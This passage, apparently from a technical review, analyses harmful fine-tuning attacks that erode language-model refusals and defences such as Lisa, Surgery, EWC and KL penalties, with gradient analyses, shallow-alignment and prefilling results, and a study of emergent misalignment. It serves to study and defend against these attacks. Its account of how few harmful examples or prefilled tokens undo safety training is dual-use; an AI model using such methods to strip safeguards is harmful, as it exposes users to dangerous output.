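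FA fell by only 1.7 points over the same range. Chance can easily move a score of this size by a point on a test of 1,000 questions. The file also had a fixed size, so the model saw 750 maths problems at the highest harmful ratio instead of 1,000, and this alone might explain the fall.

A customer has no clean run to compare with, so an FA of 10.53% would simply look like a weak model struggling with maths.

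High accuracy does not rule out an attack either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on other tasks and models with a harmful ratio of 20%. Each cell shows HS, then FA.

| Model | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.29 / 92.70 | 34.57 / 85.40 | 23.94 / 10.90 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 33.86 / 93.31 | 31.00 / 85.77 | 14.54 / 64.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.77 / 94.11 | 39.91 / 84.47 | 32.05 / 56.73 |

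On SST-2, Gemma-2-9B classified 94% of film reviews correctly but gave flagged answers to two in five harmful questions. All three models had their highest HS on SST-2, which was also the task with the best FA. FA mostly reflects how hard the task is and how capable the model was to begin with, so a provider that monitored only FA would miss the attack.

### Why scores do not transfer between papers

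Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, ran what looks like the same experiment as Nguyen and colleagues and got a much higher harmful score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B without a defence on 1,000 examples from GSM8K and BeaverTails, 10% of them harmful. HS was 71.10, compared with 15.59 for Nguyen and colleagues at the same ratio, and FA was 82.80, compared with 11.43.

Both experiments used LoRA, the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 20 epochs. They also used the same moderation model. But much else was different:

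| | Nguyen and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Safety training | Their own, on 4,972 refusals | Treated the model as already aligned |
| LoRA rank and alpha | 32 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Batch size | 16 | 32 |
| Weight updates | About 1,250 | About 625 |
| Harmful test questions | 699 from a separate evaluation set | 1,000 held back from BeaverTails |
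| Runs averaged | Three | Not stated |

The number of updates can't explain the gap, because Lu and colleagues made half as many and got a much more harmful model. The LoRA settings are a more plausible cause. LoRA software normally multiplies the learned correction $BA$ by alpha divided by the rank. That factor is 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.125 for the other model, so the same learning rate probably changed Llama-3.1-8B considerably more. The two models also had different safety training, and the test questions may have resembled the attack data more closely in one experiment than in the other. The results don't show how much each difference contributed.

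Most of the difference in FA probably comes from the models themselves, since Llama-3.1-8B is newer and much better at maths.

The effect of the harmful ratio doesn't transfer either. Lu and colleagues varied it on SST-2 for three models, again without a defence, and obtained these harmful scores:

| Harmful ratio | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.9 | 66.5 | 58.1 |
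| 10% | 67.8 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| 30% | 74.3 | 70.5 | 70.6 |

In this experiment, 50 harmful examples caused nearly all of the increase in HS, whereas on Llama-2-7B HS rose steadily with the proportion of harmful examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, HS on the same task was 71.9 in this experiment and 36.29 in the earlier one.

A defence's score therefore means little without the undefended score from the same experiment. If a defence brought HS down to 10 on GSM8K at a ratio of 10%, that would be a reduction of 86% in one set-up and 36% in the other. Even those percentages aren't comparable, because one attack was much stronger. At the same ratio on GSM8K, Booster, a defence applied during the alignment stage, had an HS of 2.91 when Nguyen and colleagues tested it and 71.5 when Lu and colleagues did.

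Other papers have even less in common. Hossain and colleagues took six common evaluations, three for safety and three for usefulness, and checked which ones four well-known defence papers had used. No two of the papers had used the same one.

### What a credible report contains

A defence paper should include an undefended run under the same conditions and repeat the comparison at several harmful ratios. In the SST-2 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended model was already almost as harmful at 5% as at 20%, so testing a defence at 10% and 20% would test it against nearly the same attack twice. Ratios below 5% would show where the damage begins. The paper should also give the size of the fine-tuning file. Nguyen and colleagues kept the ratio at 20% and found that larger files made models both better at maths and more harmful.

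One of the tested ratios of harmful examples should be zero. Without a benign-only run, a reader can't separate the damage from harmful examples from the damage the customer's ordinary data would have done anyway. The table from Lu and colleagues starts at 5%, so it can't separate the two. A benign-only run also shows how much accuracy honest customers, who are presumably most of a provider's business, lose because of the defence.

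Training with several seeds shows whether a result depends on luck, but only if the paper reports the spread as well as the average. More seeds don't make up for a small test, since every run uses the same questions. The AlpacaEval test in both papers has 105 prompts. With a win rate of around 60%, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so a 3-point difference between two defences could easily be due to chance.

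The experimenter should also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Huang and colleagues found that the harmful score (HS) keeps rising as a model takes more steps on harmful data, so a single test at the end might come just before a defence fails. Testing checkpoints also shows whether the model learned the customer's task before it became harmful. Tracking the harmful loss, the model's average prediction loss on harmful answers, takes less compute but can't replace measuring HS. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K alone, its harmful loss fell slightly while its HS hardly rose.

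Alignment, attack and test data should not share examples. Otherwise, the model may refuse a test question only because it memorised the refusal from the alignment data, or give a harmful answer it memorised from the attack data. Nguyen and colleagues found overlaps between all three in the BeaverTails subsets used by earlier papers, a problem Qi and colleagues had already noted. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built separate sets of 4,972 alignment examples, 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions. Lu and colleagues also divided BeaverTails into separate parts for the attack, the test and the defence.

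All of these examples still came from the BeaverTails family. The models that Goel and colleagues damaged were much more harmful on some prompt sets than on others, so a defence paper should include at least one test set from a different source.

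## Why a few harmful examples change the model, and why defences target the update

Fifty harmful examples in a file of 1,000 can make a model much more harmful, even when the other 950 are ordinary examples of the customer's task. This happens because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch regardless of their content, so the harmful examples change the weights along with the rest.

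Because the update averages the contributions of separate examples, a provider could in principle weaken the harmful ones without losing what the model learns from the rest of the customer's data.

### A batch with two weights

Take a model with only two weights and a batch of ten examples. Nine are benign and have the gradient (1.0, 0.1). The tenth is harmful and has the gradient (0, −4). The average is

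$$\frac{9\,(1.0,\ 0.1) + (0,\ -4)}{10} = (0.9,\ -0.31)$$

Suppose the safety loss, which is the model's loss on refusals to harmful prompts, has gradient (0, 1), so that it rises when the second weight increases. Training moves the weights against the average gradient, changing them by $(-0.9\eta, +0.31\eta)$ at learning rate $\eta$. The safety loss therefore rises by about $0.31\eta$, even though 90% of the data is benign. The nine benign examples alone would have lowered it by $0.1\eta$.

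Most of the examples are benign, but they hardly affect the second weight, so the harmful example determines which way that weight moves. With these gradients, the safety loss rises whenever more than about 2.4% of the batch is harmful. AdamW would make this worse because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. If every batch looked like this one, the second weight would move about as far as the first.

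Suppose the provider deletes the harmful gradient and still divides by ten. The average becomes (0.9, 0.09), and the safety loss falls. The loss on a benign example falls by $0.909\eta$, compared with $0.869\eta$ before, so the deletion doesn't harm the customer's training. Shrinking the harmful gradient to a fifth of its size would also stop the safety loss from rising.

The example depends on a harmful gradient being much larger than a benign one. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradients of individual examples just before the customer's run and found that, after ordinary safety training, the harmful ones were large relative to the benign ones. This would be expected from the loss function, because an aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability and SFT produces the largest gradients on improbable tokens. Successful safety training therefore makes each harmful example change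 the model more, at least at first.

The example also assumes that the customer's task hardly depends on the second weight. If the task required that weight to increase, protecting the refusals would reduce accuracy on the task. Researchers have tried to measure whether real tasks and refusals compete in this way.

### What changes in a damaged model

Huang and colleagues looked for changes that might explain the rise in harmful answers. They used 1,000 examples from BeaverTails to train Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on film reviews, harmful examples or mixtures of the two.

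Training on harmful examples alone substantially reduced the harmful loss, both on those examples and on others that the model had never seen. The model was learning to give harmful answers in general, not just memorising the ones in the training file, although the unseen examples came from a similar source. Training on film reviews alone slightly raised the harmful loss.

The loss on the refusals from the alignment stage rose as the harmful ratio increased, so the model was becoming less likely to give the refusals it had learned. In a copy of the model without safety training, this loss was high from the start and stayed high.

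Finally, Huang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. They ran the alignment data through the model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the output of each attention layer, and calculated the distance between the two sets of outputs. This distance, which they call embedding drift, also grew with the harmful ratio.

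They suggest that drift could be a cause of the lost safety, but their only evidence is that the two rise together. The copy without safety training also drifted, though less, and it had no refusals to lose. A provider could therefore use drift as a warning sign, but a model that has drifted isn't necessarily less safe.

### Forgetting refusals and relearning harmful answers

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage. When the loss on refusals rises, the model is forgetting its safety training. When the loss on harmful answers falls, the model is relearning to give them, or recovering knowledge from pretraining that safety training only hid.

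In a harmful fine-tuning attack, the model usually learns harmful answers and forgets its refusals at the same time, because raising the probability of a compliant answer lowers the probability of other responses, often the refusal. But either can happen without the other. A model that answered every prompt with the word "positive" would have forgotten its refusals without learning to give harmful answers. Another model might learn all the harmful answers in the customer's file and still refuse every other harmful request.

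Defences tend to either preserve the model's safety training or counter its harmful knowledge. Lisa is designed to preserve safety training by alternating between the customer's data and refusals, and Vaccine by training the model beforehand to withstand drift. RepNoise and Antidote are designed to remove harmful knowledge, while Booster and TAR are designed to limit its influence. Methods that target harmful knowledge rely on the provider having harmful examples similar to the attacker's.

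Huang and colleagues' survey describes two forms a perfect defence could take. In the first, the loss on the harmful examples stays high however long the customer trains, so the model never learns them. In the second, the model learns them completely but becomes no more willing to answer other harmful questions. Several methods attempt the first, but Huang and colleagues found no successful attempt at the second.

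Fine-tuning may not make a model completely forget how to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* examines a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions. The researchers converted the model's internal state at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the highest-scoring refusal and compliant tokens. In the original model, the refusal token scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning, its score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant token's score rose earlier and further.

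So the refusal signal had survived, but a stronger one overrode it. When the researchers copied internal states from one model into the other, the final layer had the greatest influence on whether the model refused. They also cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 50% by starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights. These results could help explain why a few safety examples can sometimes repair a damaged model. However, the experiment used harmless data, and a long training run on harmful examples may do more lasting damage.

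### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

A few words at the start of an answer can make such a difference because safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful prompts, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

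Forcing models without safety training to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2-7B base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had presumably learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear successful even if it only makes such openings more likely.

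Qi and colleagues tested whether real safety training takes this shortcut by comparing aligned models with their base versions on a set of harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

If safety training lowered the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changed nothing else, the complete answer would become 500 times less likely. But once past that first token, the model would continue just as the base model would. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given 5 tokens and 57.0% when given 40.

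The usual training methods teach the model little beyond opening with a refusal. Example answers written by people don't start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are few harmful answers to penalise.

Shallow safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model gave the harmful answer very little probability. The model's output probabilities also changed most at those tokens.

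Fine-tuning on harmless data also produced large gradients at the first few tokens. The aligned model tends to open its answers to ordinary requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in a dataset of database queries begin with the query itself. The gradients are large because training has to change the model's openings to match. Qi and colleagues suggest that this change also disrupts the openings of refusals, because they occupy the same positions.

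The timing of the damage supports this explanation:

| Harmless task | ASR before | ASR after 10 steps | ASR after more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

Nearly all the damage occurred in the first ten training steps, but it can continue for longer. In the database-query experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attack success rate on a newer Llama model kept rising between 5 and 20 epochs.

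Experiments that intervene on the first tokens provide stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful examples while penalising changes to its output probabilities, most strongly over the first five tokens. The attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also tests a deeper form of safety training, which teaches the model to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8%. The deeper model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens therefore seems to explain much of the damage from harmless data, and why attacks work so quickly. But fine-tuning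 on harmful examples could still break the deeper model's safety.

Later work confirms that the training method affects how far into an answer safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

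### How safety gradients relate to task gradients

If safety depends on a few opening words, it might also depend on a few directions in the weights. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared safety and task gradients in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The safety gradient comes from the loss on refusals to harmful prompts, and the task gradient comes from the loss on maths problems or database queries.

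They arranged each gradient into matrices that matched the model's weight matrices and applied singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a size $\sigma_i$, its singular value. The share that the $k$ largest patterns account for is

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

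where $r$ is the total number of patterns. If the singular values were 3, 1 and 1, the largest pattern would account for 9/11, or 82%. These are the shares for the ten largest patterns:

| Model | Safety | Maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

The safety gradient is close to low-rank: a few directions make up most of it, while the task gradients are spread over more directions. A provider could therefore protect those few directions and let the customer's training use the rest.

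However, the result may partly reflect the form of refusals rather than safety itself. Refusals tend to be short and similar to one another, and short, repetitive answers would probably give concentrated gradients on any subject. A comparison with a harmless task whose answers are just as repetitive would help settle this.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* finds a smaller difference using the Fisher matrix, which combines the gradients of many examples to show their common directions. In the model before alignment, the leading directions accounted for 49% of the measured total on safety prompts and 27% on science questions. The estimated number of important directions was 8 for safety and 11 for science, so by this measure the gradients for science questions were nearly as low-rank.

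To find out whether learning a task works against safety, Zhang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of the two gradients at each step of fine-tuning:

$$\cos(g_s, g_u) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_u}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|}$$

Here $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_u$ is the task gradient. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. A negative value means a small step that helps the task also raises the safety loss. GradShield's score has the opposite sign because it uses a measure that goes up when the model becomes safer. In the two-weight batch, the similarity is −1 for the harmful example, about 0.1 for a benign one and −0.33 for the average.

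In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gradients from harmful examples were strongly opposed to the safety gradient. For maths and database queries, the gradients' similarity to the safety gradient varied around zero and was often negative, which fits the slower damage that harmless data does. At some steps it was positive, so the same data sometimes made the model safer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one refusal example was enough to estimate the safety directions. They extracted the main directions from the gradient of a single example and from that of a whole batch, then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama, the overlap was consistently above 0.8. This may again be partly because refusals resemble one another. Because one example is enough, a defence needs little computation to recompute the directions at every step and remove the part of the customer's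 update that conflicts with them.

Such a defence assumes that conflicting gradients cause the damage, but there is evidence that they don't fully explain it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, others whose gradients conflicted little, and a random set. All of them damaged safety to a similar degree. In some experiments, 100 harmless examples raised the ASR from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The paper concludes that gradient conflict is sufficient to break safety but not necessary.

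*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a possible reason. A customer's updates may at first be perpendicular to the safety directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the loss can steer later updates towards them. A defence that checks only the current gradient could miss this. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would multiply the damage by 16. This growth pattern is hard to reconcile with the runs in which nearly all the damage came in the first ten steps, so curvature is unlikely to be the main cause in every case.

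### When harmless data should leave safety intact

Nguyen and colleagues offer a more detailed account of how training on one example affects another. They build on a method that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses to trace the effect of individual training examples, and extend it to a whole batch. Leaving out the sums over tokens, the change in the loss on a test example after one weight step is

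$$\Delta \ell(\text{test}) \approx -\frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} A(\text{test})\; K(\text{test}, i)\; G(i)$$

$G(i)$ is the difference between the model's probabilities and training answer $i$, so it is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. $K(\text{test}, i)$ measures how similar the two examples are, meaning how much a weight change made for example $i$ also shifts the token scores on the test example. $A(\text{test})$ describes how the test loss responds to those scores and is the same for every training example in the batch.

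The product of the three terms is the dot product of the test example's gradient and the training example's gradient. With a refusal as the test example, the two-weight batch gives $9 \times 0.1 - 4 = -3.1$. Multiplying by $-\eta/10$ gives a rise of $0.31\eta$, as before. The longer formula is useful because it separates two reasons a training example may have a large effect: the model gave its answer a low probability, or the training example resembles the test example.

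Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful training example has a similarity of 1 to a harmful test prompt and a $G$ of 0.98. Multiplying the two gives an influence of 0.98. A film review with a similarity of 0.01 and a $G$ of 0.5 has an influence of 0.005, so it would take almost 200 such reviews to do as much damage as the harmful example. A general instruction with a similarity of 0.1 and a $G$ of 0.9 has an influence of 0.09, so 11 of those would be enough. These counts assume that every benign example makes refusals less likely, although in practice some have the opposite effect.

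Benign data should therefore be harmless when it is dissimilar to harmful prompts. Nguyen and colleagues argue that benign data normally is dissimilar, so a batch whose update comes almost entirely from benign examples will improve the customer's task without changing refusals. This fits well with Huang and colleagues' finding that training on film reviews hardly changed their model's harmfulness.

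Database queries fit this explanation less well. They look no more like requests for bomb-making instructions than film reviews do, yet they raised one model's ASR to 45%, so similarity of subject can't be the only thing that matters. The first few tokens may again be important, because a database query opens with tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which makes $G$ large where a refusal would begin. $K$ may also be larger there than it is for the answer as a whole. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to study models that refuse too often, and analyses only the first token to keep the problem manageable. If safety training is shallow, that simplification may lose fairly little.

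The formula describes one small step, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Over a full run, the similarities change as the weights move, and small influences can add up. Nguyen and colleagues found this even in a model they had first trained so that harmful examples started with small gradients. With 20% harmful data in a file of maths problems, its harmful score reached 13.02, compared with 23.94 for a model with ordinary safety training.

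Some defences weight each example's contribution during the customer's fine-tuning run, giving small weights to examples that appear harmful. This requires a way to recognise harmful examples. A penalty on distance from the aligned model works without one, because it adds its own gradient to the update, which pulls the model back regardless of which examples moved it.

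## Penalising distance from the aligned model

A provider can allow the customer's fine-tuning run but penalise movement away from the aligned model it starts from. The training program then minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times some measure of distance from that starting point.

Suppose the model has a single weight $w$, which is 0 in the aligned model, and the customer's data pull it towards 1. With a task loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, training settles where the two slopes cancel:

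$$(w-1) + \lambda w = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The weight moves all the way to 1 at $\lambda = 0$, halfway at $\lambda = 1$, and only 0.1 at $\lambda = 9$. The basic limit of a uniform penalty is that it shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. These distances are the same whether moving to 1 teaches the model to sort film reviews or to explain how to make a bomb.

Such a penalty can still work if the task needs less movement than the attack. Say the model's refusals fail once $w$ passes 0.5, and the model can sort film reviews once $w$ reaches 0.3. Any $\lambda$ between 1 and about 2.3 then gives a model that does the task and still refuses. If a maths task needs $w$ to reach 0.7, no value of $\lambda$ gives a model that does both.

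The penalty also works better when most of the file is benign. Suppose the 90% of examples that are benign pull only on one weight, and the 10% that are harmful pull only on another. The two weights settle at $0.9/(0.9+\lambda)$ and $0.1/(0.1+\lambda)$, or 0.75 and 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.3$. But harmful examples tend to have larger gradients in an aligned model, which reduces this advantage, and the advantage disappears if the whole file is harmful.

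A provider would like a measure of distance that penalises harmful changes more than useful ones. How well a measure does this depends largely on where in the model the distance is measured.

### Distance between weights

The plain squared distance treats every weight alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 as a way to stop networks forgetting old tasks, charges more for the weights that mattered to the old task:

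$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{aligned}})^2$$

The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$, computed on examples of the old task. To protect refusals, a provider would calculate it once from a set of refusals, then store each weight's importance and aligned value. In the one-weight example, $w$ now settles at $1/(1+\lambda F)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with $F = 9$ moves 0.1 and a weight with $F = 0.1$ moves 0.91. EWC could therefore let the model learn the fine-tuning task while blocking harmful changes, provided that the two depend on different weights.

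EWC did badly in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Llama-2-7B with a file of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest film reviews. HS was 41.8, compared with 51.6 for ordinary SFT, but FA was only 11.6%, compared with 95.0%. Guessing between the two labels would get about half the reviews right, so the model had presumably not learned to answer with a label. A weaker penalty might have done better, but the comparison includes only one EWC result per file.

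Lisa, the method that paper proposes, brings refusals into the customer's run. The program trains on refusals for 100 steps, then on the customer's file for 900, and repeats. In both phases it adds a proximal term, a penalty on distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase. The quantity to minimise in each phase is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phase}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

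where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{phase}}$ is the loss on the refusals or on the customer's file, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ stands for the weights at the end of the previous phase, and $\rho$ is the penalty strength. Each phase only takes its fixed number of steps towards the minimum.

The reference point moves with every phase, so Lisa does not tie the model to the original aligned weights. The proximal term slows the model's movement, and the refusals determine where it ends up. In the one-weight example with $\rho = 9$, suppose the refusals pull the weight towards 0 as strongly as the customer's data pull it towards 1. The first customer phase takes the weight to 0.1, the refusal phase takes it back to 0.09, and the next customer phase takes it to 0.18. After many cycles it swings between about 0.47 and 0.53. Without the refusals, the reference point would still move, each phase would cover a tenth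 of the remaining distance, and the weight would creep all the way to 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges to a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel, provided that $\rho$ exceeds a bound on how fast the gradients can change. The model may still be unsafe at that point, because the loss on the customer's file includes the attacker's examples.

On the film reviews, a stronger proximal term made the model much safer at little cost:

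| $\rho$ | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a clean file already gave an HS of 34.6 in this set-up, so little of the attack's damage remained at $\rho = 10$.

The team also ran the proximal term without refusal steps. They say it then keeps the model near its starting point, so this version is simply a penalty on distance from the aligned weights. On film reviews with 10% harmful data, HS was 32.3 and FA was 87.3%, which made it safer than Lisa but somewhat less accurate. On maths problems, FA was 4.2%, compared with 4.3% for a model trained only on refusals and 22.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. As in the one-weight example, the same penalty let the model learn most of the film-review task but none of the maths task.

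### Distance between representations

Other penalties measure what happens inside the model when it reads text. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2024, runs the current model and the aligned model on the same examples and penalises the squared distance between their internal vectors:

$$R(\theta) = \|x_\theta - x_{\text{aligned}}\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the concatenation of the vectors that the model passes from layer to layer, taken at every fifth layer and every token. The penalty needs no safety data, because the customer's own examples serve as the input.

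Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested LDIFS against emergent misalignment, a different kind of damage from the one most of this literature studies. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrowly bad answers, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, one subject at a time, with 5,400 examples each. Averaged over the four subjects, 18.8% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, both with LDIFS and with no defence. The penalty also made almost no difference to how well the model learned harmless tasks, so at the chosen strength it may hardly have restrained the model.

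Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, penalise one particular internal pattern instead of distance in general. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, components that decide how much each token draws on the others. Heads often put a large share of their attention on a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink value $\alpha_h$ of head $h$ is the average attention that the other tokens give to that token. Surgery compares it on harmful questions with harmful answers and on harmful questions with refusals:

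$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal}), \qquad R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max(0, d_h)$$

with $H$ the number of heads. A head with a sink value of 0.6 on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals adds 0.1 to the sum, and a head with the values reversed adds nothing.

This pattern was chosen partly because of a correlation. In models trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive $d_h$ rose slightly, from 553 to 580, as the harmful ratio went from 0 to 50%. An experiment that switched off heads with a positive $d_h$ provides stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that switching them off makes the model less harmful, although one sentence in their account of the experiment describes the opposite result.

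The formula has no term for distance from the aligned model, so the model can move any distance in directions that leave $d_h$ unchanged. Surgery therefore avoids the limit of the one-weight example, but it needs harmful answers as well as refusals at every step. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, of which 0 to 20% were harmful and the rest were maths. HS averaged 8.4 with Surgery and 23.1 without a defence, and FA was slightly higher with Surgery, at 68.7% compared with 65.6%. The attack examples and the provider's harmful examples came from the same dataset, which favours the defence, but HS also fell from 28.8 to 9.5 on test questions from HarmBench.

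### Distance between output probabilities

A fixed KL penalty compares what the two models would write. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{aligned}})$$

with the divergence averaged over the customer's own examples, so again the provider needs no safety data. With LoRA it doesn't even need a second copy of the model. The program switches the small matrices off and runs the same example again to get the aligned model's probabilities.

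Kaczér and colleagues found that this penalty, at $\lambda = 0.1$, cut the average rate of misaligned answers from 18.8% to 1.6%. They then tested whether a model could still learn harmless tasks under it, including algebra with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score from about 0% to between 30% and 38% on three versions of this task, but with the KL penalty the score stayed at 0% or 1%. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

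The penalty did not interfere with every new skill. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model's score rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. The difference from the algebra is probably that the aligned model did not strongly favour any answer in Faroese, whereas it gave high probability to the usual meaning of the plus sign, which training had to change. Harmful fine-tuning resembles the algebra because the aligned model gives high probability to refusing, and the attacker's data trains it to respond differently. A penalty on output probabilities therefore can't distinguish a customer's attempt to redefine plus from an attempt to remove refusals.

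Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding data, as Lisa does, without a distance penalty. They mixed in 5% of harmless instruction examples, choosing those that deliberately misaligned models gave much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut misaligned answers by 94% on average and left performance on the swapped-symbol algebra intact. Most of the results come from single runs, and the study did not measure compliance with harmful requests, so it does not show that the same mixture would stop an attacker.

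### Choosing the penalty strength

The value of $\lambda$ can only be interpreted alongside the penalty it multiplies. Lisa's default is 1, Kaczér and colleagues used 0.1 for KL, and Surgery uses 300, because a squared distance between weights and a difference in attention are on quite different scales. A provider has to try several values to find a good one.

The harmful score does not always fall as the penalty grows. Here are some of the results for Surgery on maths problems, with HS first and FA second:

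| $\lambda$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0 / 67.4 | 24.5 / 90.2 |
| 10 | 10.7 / 68.1 | 17.5 / 90.4 |
| 300 | 8.9 / 68.5 | 11.3 / 90.8 |
| 500 | 8.4 / 68.4 | 22.2 / 86.7 |

On Llama, any $\lambda$ of 10 or more worked well. On Qwen, raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 doubled HS and reduced accuracy, so a provider cannot assume that a higher value is safer.

The best value also depends on the customer's task. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied defences that mix a safety loss with the customer's loss:

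$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

Dividing by $1-\alpha$ shows that this is a penalty with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 0.8$ corresponds to $\lambda = 4$. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task, varied $\alpha$, and looked for the range of $\alpha$ in which the model improved significantly at the task while the loss of safety stayed under control. The range was fairly wide for code generation but narrow for mathematical reasoning, where safety fell sharply beyond it. For some pairs of tasks, the ranges barely overlapped.

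They report that a higher $\alpha$ improves the task and harms safety, which is puzzling because their formula puts $\alpha$ on the safety loss. Presumably either the formula or the description is the wrong way round. Either way, the ranges would differ between tasks, so a provider that fixes one value for everybody would have to choose between weak protection for some customers and poor results for others. It could instead train each customer's model at several strengths and release the most accurate one that passes a safety test, but this would require several training runs per job. Other researchers let the penalty vary by example, so that it tightens only when the data look risky.

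### What theory says about the trade-off

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) work out how much safety and task performance a provider could lose under two kinds of constraint. They define the safety gap $G_s$ as the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could have on that data. The task gap $G_f$ is the same difference on the customer's data.

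One kind of constraint adds $\lambda$ times the loss on a set of safety examples, as in the formula with $\alpha$. The provider may no longer have the original safety data, so the theory allows for a substitute. The safety gap is then at most a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, plus terms that grow with the difference between the substitute and the original. The task gap obeys

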